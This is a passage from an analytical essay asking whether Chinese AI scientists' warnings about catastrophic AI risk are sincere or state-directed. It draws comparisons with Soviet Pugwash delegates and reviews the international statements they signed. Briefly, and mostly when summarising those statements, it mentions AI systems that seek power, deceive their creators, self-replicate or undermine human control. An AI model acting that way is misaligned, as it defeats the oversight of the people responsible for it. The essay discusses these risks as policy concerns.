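An intellectual's standing could also change even if their opinions did not. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Goldman identified a group of "disestablished intellectuals". Many had been active in the reformist administration of the 1980s under Hu Yaobang, a Party leader who later fell from favour. According to Cheek, they went on to fill university posts, publishing ventures and new businesses in the 1990s. Their standing had depended on which leaders were in charge, so scientists who seem secure today could also lose theirs if the leadership changes.

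In dasReispapier's interview *Chinese Intellectuals*, Cheek says that China's system of ideological control demands outward conformity, and that intellectuals have been very good at thinking independently without necessarily opposing the government, but he does not claim that they speak freely. In *The "Directed Public" of China's Public Intellectuals*, Cheek (2010) notes that a Guangzhou magazine named the country's 50 leading public intellectuals in 2004 and that such lists then stopped. He writes that the intellectuals survived, but in a public sphere that the Party directs.

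Perry (2019) gives a less flattering account, arguing that "educated acquiescence", the willingness of educated people to go along with their rulers, is a major source of support for the regime, as it was for the emperors, whose examinations drew talented men into government service. Her argument is compatible with Cheek's, because a scientist could reach his own conclusions about superintelligence and still help keep the Party in power by never applying the same scepticism to politics.

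### Soviet scientists at the Pugwash meetings

The Pugwash conferences are a closer parallel, since they brought scientists from rival powers together over a danger to all of humanity. The first took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the organisers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

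The Soviet participants were both. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, found that the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences usually directed them before each conference to push the Party line. The Party's Central Committee approved the four-man delegation of 1957. One of the four, officially a translator and aide, was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB.

That summer the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the Party use the growing scientists' movement against nuclear tests to strengthen its demand for disarmament, and the Central Committee agreed. Lüscher reports that by 13 August, 198 Soviet scientists had followed the Party's order to sign a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars assembled in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov told them how happy they were that the government shared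 their opinion of nuclear weapons. This was state-sanctioned signaling, but that doesn't mean the signatories were indifferent to nuclear war.

Their instructions and loyalties did limit what they would discuss. In October 1956 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was planning the first conference, asked Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior official of the Soviet Academy, about the uprising that had just begun in Hungary. Topchiev replied that he could hardly give an accurate account, because no Soviet newspapers were available in Wales and the English ones contradicted each other. Lüscher judges that men like Topchiev shared their foreign colleagues' belief that scientists had a duty to speak about nuclear war, but would not or could not separate that duty from Soviet foreign policy.

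The delegates also brought ideas home. Evangelista studied the peace movements in *Unarmed Forces*, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers on both sides. He concludes that such networks sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy, because they gave a closed society information and ideas.

Missile defence is one of his examples. American strategists had come to think that each side should remain vulnerable to the other's missiles, so that neither would dare strike first. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recount that Soviet Pugwash members did not at first accept this reasoning, and that American members worked hard to persuade them that defences should be limited or banned. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. If Evangelista is right about Pugwash's part in preparing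 it, scientists the Party had chosen and briefed helped spread an argument that the Party had not given them.

According to Lüscher, the Soviet nuclear physicist Andrei Sakharov helped bring about the Soviet suspension of nuclear tests in March 1958 through his own initiative from within the system. He later became the country's best-known dissident, and in a 1982 letter to Pugwash he called its Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, presents the letter as a rare criticism of Soviet science diplomacy from inside the Soviet bloc. Sakharov and Evangelista could both be right, since Sakharov was complaining about how delegates behaved at the meetings and Evangelista was tracing what reached the Soviet leadership afterwards.

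China has its own precedent in the Pugwash conferences. Gordon Barrett's *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* uses Chinese archives to show that senior Party officials helped select the country's participants, shape their message and set their objectives. One aim was to win over sympathetic foreign scientists. Another, in 1960, may have been to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Barrett's later chapter, *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), attributes more freedom to the scientists. They were present at the meetings, often overseas, so they had some choice in how they conducted conversations and reported them.

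John Krige, a historian who reviewed Barrett's research in the forum that Evangelista introduced, objects that it overlooks Western delegates' own ties to governments. He gives the example of Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who needed no instructions because he could be relied on to express the views then under discussion in Washington. A Chinese academician who has spent decades among officials may likewise share their views without taking orders from them.

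### Where the Soviet comparison fails

The Soviet record shows that someone the state allows to speak can still hold and spread his own ideas. We can't infer from it how often this happens in China, where circumstances differ in several ways.

Soviet leaders were already calling for a ban on nuclear weapons when their scientists joined the campaign, so the scientists' warnings suited official policy. Chinese policy puts heavy weight on developing AI. Chinese scientists can call for AI to be kept under control without contradicting that policy, but those who call for a halt to building something are going against official policy in a way the Soviet delegates of 1957 were not.

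Pugwash also worked mostly in private. By 1960 its organisers had adopted a policy that Sachse, co-editor of the book containing Lüscher's chapter, sums up as "private, but not secret". Nobody was to publicise the 1960 Moscow conference without consulting the organising committee. This privacy helped scientists carry messages between governments. Yao and Zeng, by contrast, often give their warnings in public, where officials have more reason to care how the warnings sound and speakers have less opportunity to change anyone's mind.

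Soviet campaigners' influence on policy depended on how the state worked. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after the political changes of 1989 they became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them adopted. A Chinese scientist could likewise have considerable freedom to speak but little influence over policy, or the reverse. Persuading the top leadership might also achieve less in China than it did in the Soviet Union, because companies build much of China's AI, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to the Soviet state alone.

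The most serious difference is in the evidence. Historians know the Party ordered the 198 signatures because they have read its records and the delegates' reports, but no comparable archive is open for Chinese AI policy. If officials had given Yao or Zeng instructions, outsiders would probably not know, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that the two scientists had none.

### Weighing the evidence: an invented example

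Without the archives, readers have to rely on public facts, many of which fit every explanation. Evidence is diagnostic if it is clearly more likely under one explanation than under the others. The 198 Soviet signatures are poor evidence of belief, because a scientist who feared nuclear war and one who merely obeyed orders would both have signed.

A small calculation shows how this works. All the numbers in it are invented, and they do not describe any real scientist. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a certain scientist is "sincere", meaning that she speaks from conviction and nobody told her to, or "instructed", meaning that she would not have spoken without orders. The odds are 1 to 1. For each new piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by a ratio:

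new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if she is sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if she is instructed)

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if instructed | Ratio | Odds of sincere to instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| A state newspaper reprints her warning | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 2 to 3 |
| She signs a text contrary to policy | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 4 to 1 |

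The reprint lowers the probability that she is sincere, rather than instructed, from 50 to 40 per cent. Her signature then raises it to 80 per cent, because an instructed scientist would hardly ever sign such a text. Most sincere scientists would not sign either, so if she had declined, the probability would have fallen only from 40 to about 33 per cent.

The calculation assumes that a scientist who speaks is either sincere or instructed, never both. But a scientist may believe what they say and also have been asked by a ministry to say it, while another may speak only to look farsighted. A more careful calculation would give each of these cases its own row, but that would mean inventing more numbers.

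It also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that a reprint makes a signature no more or less likely among sincere scientists, or among instructed ones. This could easily be false. Officials might pick a few scientists to impress foreigners, have the newspapers promote them and encourage them to sign something bold so that they seem independent. Among instructed scientists with a reprint, the chance of signing might then be 0.2 instead of 0.05. The ratio for the signature would fall from 6 to 1.5, and the odds would go back to 1 to 1. Much of the disagreement about the real signatures is over whether Beijing would want its scientists to sign such texts.

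## Evidence that the scientists believe what they say

The case for the scientists' sincerity depends on what they have said and done in public. It has four premises:

1. Several of them raised the danger before officials showed much interest in it.
2. They gave many of their warnings in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted those warnings abroad.
3. They disagree about when the danger will arrive, what causes it and what to do about it, which is unlikely if they share a script.
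4. Some of them have put staff and money into the problem.

Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen provide the best test, because they have spoken mostly inside China.

### Before officials took an interest

In January 2015 Huang asked in a Chinese weekly newspaper whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to Elmgren's summary in Logogram, Huang saw no fundamental obstacle, since engineers could imitate the brain in hardware or in simulation. Such machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. But he was more hopeful than alarmed. He expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". The article is good evidence that he took superhuman machines seriously in 2015, but only slight evidence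 that he feared them.

By 2021 his tone was darker. In June of that year he, Gao Wen and five others published the paper that called catastrophe the default result of runaway self-improvement. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and systems that might become conscious and stop obeying. They also complained that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe. Three months later, the science ministry's committee issued its norms on human control, which Sheehan treats as the first hint that such worries had reached policy. Xi endorsed the principle of human control in October 2023, in China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Andrew Yao had been mentioning AI safety in talks since about 2020.

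One objection is that state institutions were already paying for this kind of work. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the 2021 paper through a consulting project on AI security and technological self-reliance. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used money from his institute for a 2020 article in which he argued that ethical rules and corporate self-restraint would struggle to contain the risks of "strong AI". This funding shows that the subject was safe to study, but not that officials had asked for warnings about superintelligence. The engineering academy's project title does not mention AGI, and Huang and his co-authors took much of their reasoning from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It seems more likely that they brought the idea to officials than the reverse.

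Huang may also have been following a foreign fashion. In June 2014 *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, reported Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. The following February a translated American essay on superintelligence spread widely on WeChat. William Wang, an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, was irritated and asked in a Chinese column whether its theory was science or junk. Huang's article came out a month before the essay reached WeChat, but well after Hawking's warning. Even if he took up the subject because it was fashionable, he was still writing and speaking about it ten years later.

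Timing is weaker evidence of Zhang Bo's sincerity. He made his remark about lost control in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release but more than a year after the ministry's norms. He was also talking about neural networks that already existed. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", and people generally apply the phrase to anything that falls short of control. Zhang probably meant what he said, but foreigners who take it as a prediction of extinction misunderstand him. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging.

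The timing of a scientist's statements about AI risk is weak evidence of motive if they were made after 2022. ChatGPT gave scientists everywhere a reason to talk about the subject, and Chinese officials became more interested in it during the same period.

### What they told Chinese audiences

Elmgren points out that most of these statements were in Chinese, which counts against the idea that they were a performance for foreigners. He adds that the three scientists are among the most authoritative people an ordinary Chinese reader will have heard discuss AI's effects on society. Even if the warnings were a trick to reassure foreigners, their main effect so far has been on opinion in China.

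They did get some promotion abroad, however. Zhang Bo spoke in 2022 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The next day the state's English-language newspaper *China Daily* ran a report by Cui (2022), in *Experts*, with comments from Zhang and a photograph of foreign guests at the forum. One news story does not amount to a campaign, but Zhang would have known that foreigners were listening.

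Zeng Yi has warned Chinese audiences about AI as well as foreign ones. In May 2023 he defended the proposed six-month pause in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* (Shen, 2023). He said that companies were rushing into large models while few people explained how to prevent the risks. He thought six months would not be enough, but would be much better than making no preparations. He also thought that AI mattered as much as climate change and might be more urgent. If Zeng had backed the pause only to impress foreigners, he would have had little reason to defend it in a Shanghai newspaper.

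Elmgren suspects that some experts want international prestige. Experts who address a Chinese audience could still have this motive, but it explains Huang's early interest poorly, because an article in a Chinese weekly would have done little for his reputation abroad in 2015.

It fits Zhou better. He says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he started speaking publicly about safety much later. Sheehan notes that the July 2024 conference where Zhou called for more safety research was also his first public appearance as head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou's best-known idea, the "AI-45° law", is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Elmgren points out that the graph Zhou used to explain it resembled one published shortly before by METR, an American group that tests AI models. Zhou may have borrowed the graph because he found it convincing, or because it was fashionable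 among people whose approval he wanted.

### Disagreements among the scientists

In August 1957, 198 Soviet scientists followed a common script when they signed a disarmament statement. The Chinese scientists' warnings are much less uniform.

| Scientist | What worries him | What he proposes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Machines that learn almost everything and run thousands of times faster than people; slower harms, such as masses of poor AI-written text | Stronger defences, with as much investment in risk as in development | Logogram |
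| Zhang Bo | Neural networks that people cannot explain or reliably control; in future, machines with "subjective consciousness" | A new kind of AI that combines data with explicit knowledge; testing throughout development; laws against misuse | Logogram |
| Zhou Bowen | Safety research that lags behind capability | Safety as part of a model's design, not something added later | Logogram |
| Zeng Yi | Companies that push ahead before anyone is ready for the risks | A pause to deal with potential risks first | Shen |

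They also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Huang has predicted since 2015 that it will come around 2045. A text on the website of Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, puts it perhaps ten or even twenty years away. Yao said in 2025 that it was coming faster than expected.

Some disagreements are about whether anyone should build such systems at all. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist unrelated to the Shanghai laboratory, advised colleagues in the magazine of the China Computer Federation not to work actively on AGI. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with a weak version of AI. In 2021 Huang and his co-authors wrote that AGI should only serve people passively and should not learn on its own initiative. Zhang Bo thinks this is impossible, because machines cannot become intelligent unless people give them "a certain degree of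 freedom and initiative". Outside this group, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reviews four proposed technical responses to catastrophic AI risk and notes that critics often find one of them too idealistic.

This variety makes it unlikely that the scientists are following a common script, but it is weaker evidence against looser direction. Officials could signal that AI risk was an acceptable subject and let each scientist choose the words. The scientists would then still disagree about details on which no leader had an opinion. They could also still be sincere, since scientists who choose their own words will mostly say what they think.

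### What their laboratories do

A laboratory director who commits researchers and computing power to safety gives stronger evidence of belief than one who only talks about risk, especially when the government's priority is to catch up with the United States. Zhou does well on this measure. Sheehan describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of China's most prolific producers of technical safety research, and in 2024 the laboratory co-wrote a report urging governments to fund such research as a public good.

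Some of this work has little to do with catastrophe. Zhou has presented his SafeWork research as his main effort to build safety into AI from the start. Elmgren finds no obvious fundamental difference between how its central model, SafeWork-R1, was trained and how leading models are usually trained. Other SafeWork projects check AI-written code, reduce false answers or save computing power. The laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities are better evidence of concern about severe risks.

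Zhou also inherited some of this interest. Two years before he first appeared as director, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), two of whom worked at the laboratory's governance research centre, examined bias, privacy, reliability and environmental harm from large models in *Ethics and governance of general models*. The laboratory may therefore have moved towards graver dangers under Zhou, but other Chinese researchers were moving the same way. Slides by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks Chinese safety research, describe growing attention to power-seeking by AI systems and to chemical and biological misuse. The laboratory's output, much of which the state pays for, is therefore better evidence about the institution than about Zhou's own convictions.

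Huang's institute, BAAI, hosted a full day of talks on AI safety in June 2023, with leading Chinese and Western scientists, but has produced little safety research of its own. Huang has called for as much investment in work on risk as in development but doubted that it would happen, and BAAI's own record seems to confirm his doubt. This could mean that his worry is shallow, or that he sincerely expects AGI to turn out well. Elmgren suggests, half in jest, that Huang may consider utopia more likely than doom. That would fit the hopeful tone of his 2015 article and his later description of AGI as a guardian of civilisation.

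### Muddled arguments and a company to promote

Some of these arguments are unclear, which might not be expected from someone who had worried about AI for years. In the 2021 paper, Huang and his co-authors treat "consciousness" in one place as something researchers should develop, and elsewhere as the quality that would let a system escape control. They also recommend evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AI human values. But in the next paragraph they say that reproducing the way evolution gave humans their values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating an entire brain.

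Elmgren also finds Zhou's plan for safe AGI thin, because it lists some research goals as if they were working techniques. In 2025 Huang claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of the pause letter he had signed, a claim Elmgren considers implausible.

Elmgren has the impression that these ideas have never faced hard debate. That is a reason to doubt how deeply the scientists have thought about them, but only a weak reason to doubt their honesty. If the 2021 paper were propaganda, it would probably be tidier.

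Zhang Bo may have a commercial motive for his warnings, because he holds a post at the security company RealAI. Such a company could benefit from his warnings about deepfakes and unreliable models and from his calls for rigorous testing. The motive explains his remarks on superintelligence less well, because customers are unlikely to buy protection against a machine that does not exist. In 2022 he also dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons, which he would have had no reason to do if he were trying to frighten customers. He may have taken the post because he already cared about the subject, so commercial interest and sincere concern are hard to separate.

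### Why sincerity does not show freedom

Based on this evidence, Huang probably believes that machines will surpass people and could become dangerous, and Zhang Bo probably believes that neural networks are already hard to control. It is less clear whether Zhou believes what he says, because he began to speak about safety when it was already becoming respectable. His laboratory's work is some evidence that he does.

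This evidence does not establish how freely the scientists can speak, because employers and censors have left all of them alone, and others with less acceptable opinions may have kept quiet. Suppose ten scientists fear losing control of AI. Seven want firmer regulation, and three think the state's own AI programme is the main danger. If only the seven speak in public, every warning that foreigners hear will be sincere, even though the other three have kept silent out of fear.

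To know how free the scientists are, we would need to see what happens when one of them says something officials dislike. The domestic record of Huang, Zhang and Zhou contains almost no such case. The nearest is Zhang's remark that "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" if we want machines to become intelligent. This is awkward for the government, whose official principle is that AI must always remain under human control, and Zhang does not seem to have suffered for it. But Elmgren gives no date for the remark, so Zhang may have made it before the principle existed. He was also making an abstract point about the nature of intelligence, and an official could easily have read it without noticing any conflict with policy.

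## Signing statements written abroad

Signing a foreign statement comes closer to such a test, because signatories do not fully control the wording. Between March 2023 and April 2026, scientists working in China signed at least nine statements on severe AI risk that foreigners wrote or helped to write. Most of the statements ask governments to cooperate or regulate, and two ask AI developers to stop.

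### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng Yi signed it, according to MIRI, and so did Huang Tiejun, according to Logogram. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, names some less prominent signatories. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought humanity had only a couple of years before AI outgrew it. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models, but said he did not agree with everything in the letter.

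A pause went against Chinese policy. The government had adopted a national plan for developing AI in 2017, and in its 2021 norms the science ministry asked for human control of AI without asking developers to stop. But GPT-4 was American, so a pause on more powerful models would have delayed American companies first.

The idea of a pause could be discussed inside a state institution. Within two weeks of the letter's publication, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, polled people across China about it. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that about 27 per cent of the 566 respondents backed a pause. The survey was anonymous and online, and most respondents already used large AI models, so they were not typical of the public.

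The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, counted three Chinese signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua. The list also includes Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The statement does not commit anyone to a particular policy, so it hardly conflicted with Chinese policy. Two months later, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

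### Five joint statements

Chinese and Western scientists write the IDAIS statements together. Participants in the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, agreed that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted governments to register powerful models and require independent audits. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines, and all its copies, and leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI, signed the statement. Eleven days earlier, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports an international institution to govern AI. The scientists' call for coordination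 fitted that policy, but the audits and the spending target went beyond it.

The Chinese version is at least as strong as the English. It says that AI *will* pose an existential risk, where the English says "may". This could be a translation mistake, because the Chinese version of the 2026 London statement also changes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. But both Chinese versions keep the warning that people could lose control of AI, so the signatories were not hiding it from Chinese readers.

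The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, in partnership with BAAI. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK quotes another red line, against systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, by International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists 13 signatories from mainland China, including five of the seven scientists, ByteDance's head of research, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page published by the research group FAR.AI. The organisers had an obvious interest in reporting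 a warm reception.

In Venice that September, participants proposed international agreements for AI emergencies and said developers of the most capable models should show that they are safe before releasing them. Futurism criticized the statement as relatively vague about the risks. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, "including China", have used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. If he is right, the signatories were advising Beijing as well as warning it. However, Zhang co-founded IDAIS and might overrate its influence.

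The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was very close to official policy. Its 15 signatories from mainland China included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry. The signatories warned that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control, and called for red lines that an international body could help verify. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the meeting ended, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

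The London meeting of April 2026 was mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The participants wanted governments and developers to agree on dangerous levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, so the demand would affect them directly.

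### Red lines and a prohibition in 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its prominent supporters include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue Lan, and its list of *Individual Signatories* adds Huang and several other Chinese researchers. The AI company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), BAAI and Zeng's Beijing safety institute signed as organisations. China already wanted global rules but had not committed to this deadline.

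The campaign's examples of possible red lines include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, which could embarrass Beijing. But the organisers do not endorse any specific red line, so the Chinese signatories did not have to take a position on surveillance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is much blunter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably".

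The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, names Yao and Z.ai chief executive Zhang Peng as signatories in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. For Ya-Qin Zhang, the sources are press reports, including Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, which also names Yao. Neither the newsletter nor the Asia Business Daily article mentions Zeng or Xue, but each names only a few signatories, so their absence does not show that they declined.

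China had no policy of prohibiting superintelligence, and the government was promoting AI as a source of economic growth. The statement was also unusual in requiring public support. It would give the public a say in whether laboratories, including those the Chinese state funds, may develop superintelligence, whereas the IDAIS statements leave decisions to regulators and experts.

The table counts people with posts in mainland China, plus Fu Ying. The last column is a judgement based on the official positions described above.

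| Statement | Main demand | Confirmed Chinese signatories | Source for the names | Distance from Chinese policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | Huang, Zeng and at least four others | Logogram; MIRI; Communications Today | Large |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and two others | Center for AI Safety | Small |
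| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Registration, audits, shutdown at red lines | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Moderate |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | 13, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Moderate |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, evidence of safety before release | 12, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Zeng | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* | Moderate |
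| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks and verifiable red lines | 15, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Small |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | At least nine, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Moderate |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Yao, Zhang Peng; Ya-Qin Zhang according to the press | Future of Life Institute; Asia Business Daily | Large |
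| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Testing, and delayed release of dangerous models | At least Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Moderate |

Ya-Qin Zhang's signature on the Venice statement is less certain than the others. He helped convene the meeting, and FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory, but the other list of signatories omits him.

### Why a call to stop is better evidence

Beijing has good reasons to like statements that ask for cooperation. They support its case for global rules made through the United Nations, and they treat China as an equal of the United States. The London signatories, for example, give the two countries "a particular responsibility for coordination". Some of the language also resembles that of Chinese officials. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to "rein in reckless competition", and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos of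 "reckless competition among countries".

A signature on such a statement is therefore poor evidence that the signer believes it, as it was for the Soviet scientists in 1957. A signature on a call to stop development is better evidence of belief, because officials who want rapid development would be less likely to request it. It is also better evidence that scientists can speak freely, since it shows a state employee asking for something the government is not doing.

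The two kinds sometimes overlap. The Beijing red lines would prohibit some systems, and the London statement calls for delays. The October 2025 statement may also be milder than it looks. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Stuart Russell describes it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. On his reading, Yao was asking for much the same thing as at Oxford, where the signatories wanted developers to satisfy regulators before releasing their most advanced models.

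Russell's reading brings the statement closer to China's own principle that AI must remain under human control. But the statement still conflicts with Chinese policy, which is to maintain control while development continues, because development would have to stop until scientists and the public were satisfied.

### What happened after they signed

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were still in their posts at Tsinghua in June 2026, eight months after the superintelligence statement. In March, Yao had hosted a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, the foreign organisation behind IDAIS, at his college. Zhang attended that year's Boao Forum, a conference with strong state backing.

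Tsinghua also publicised the London declaration. Zhang's institute posted the full text in Chinese and English on 27 May, including the passages on delaying releases and losing control of AI. A week later, Yao's institute posted an English notice that lists a writer, an editor and a reviewer, so people at the university had read at least the notice before it appeared. This is good evidence that the university was comfortable with the London declaration, but not that it would have been as comfortable with a prohibition.

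Zeng kept his access to official platforms too. In July 2023, after signing both of that year's letters, he spoke at the UN Security Council. He later co-led a report published by the World Internet Conference, which the CAC, China's internet regulator, organises. Its warning was about as grave as the ones he had signed abroad. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report says that advancing AI threatens international security "and even human survival", and it discusses losing control of systems that approach superintelligence.

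Some of the texts Zeng has presented in China are milder. In 2025, at a conference of a Belt and Road science alliance, he and a Cambridge researcher launched a joint statement on the duties of AI researchers. The text, which Beijing Normal University published, opens with AI's mix of opportunities and challenges and includes a call for researchers to be neutral, responsible and far-sighted.

Superintelligence remained open to public discussion in China after October 2025. That autumn, an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank warned about humans losing control of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The following February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued against an AI arms race and for an international body to coordinate safety. *China Daily* is mainly for foreign readers, so the article does not show what a Chinese-language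 newspaper would print.

These facts make a serious public punishment for signing unlikely, at least for the most prominent scientists. They can't rule out a private reprimand.

### Was signing cheap, or convenient for Beijing?

The consequences of signing a foreign statement depend, for a Chinese academician, on how officials react. Officials could easily notice that Yao had signed the superintelligence statement, because foreign newspapers named him among the Chinese signatories. Signing that statement online took only a minute, and tens of thousands of people did so. IDAIS statements take considerably more effort, because participants spend several days discussing each one.

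The suspicion that these statements suit Beijing because they restrain American companies is strongest for the 2023 pause letter. By October 2025, Chinese companies had moved closer to the leaders, and a prohibition would have restrained them too. Asia Business Daily noted the shock that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had caused abroad.

Zhang Peng's signature makes the suspicion less plausible but does not remove it. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) finds that he was the only member of leadership at eight leading AI companies who had signed. He was asking for a limit on his own industry, but a company or country that is behind can gain from a halt at the frontier. His signature is therefore stronger evidence against state direction if he thought Z.ai had a realistic chance of building superintelligence itself.

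Officials may also have given permission in private, beyond the usual approval for trips abroad. They knew about the Beijing and Shanghai statements soon after the scientists agreed on them, because the scientists presented the statements to them in person. The CAICT signatures suggest that at least part of the government was content with the Shanghai text.

Being allowed to sign is different from being asked to sign, though. If Yao asked for permission and an official agreed, the statement could still reflect his own view, and the official's consent would show that the limits on his speech were fairly wide.

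The red lines call's public list of supporters describes Audrey Tang as Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, titles Beijing does not recognise. This is slight evidence against official planning of the Chinese signatures, because diplomats arranging them would probably have objected to that wording. But signatories do not usually choose how an organiser describes other supporters, and they may not have seen the final list.

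### The people who did not sign

The published names are a biased sample because nobody publishes a list of scientists whose employers told them not to sign. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. Two researchers from the laboratory signed the statement, but International Dialogues on AI Safety does not list Zhou as a signatory. He may have disagreed with the text, preferred not to commit a state-backed laboratory to it, or been told not to sign, and the list does not show which.

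The anonymous 2023 survey suggests that public signatures understate support for a pause among Chinese people familiar with AI. About 155 of the 566 respondents supported a pause, while only a handful of people in China are known to have signed the letter. But in any country, most people who agree with an open letter never sign it, so the gap is poor evidence that fear kept people from signing. According to the Future of Life Institute, nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed the superintelligence statement by November 2025. Nobody at Meta or xAI had signed it either, although their employees did not need Beijing's approval.

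## Arguing ahead of policy from inside the system

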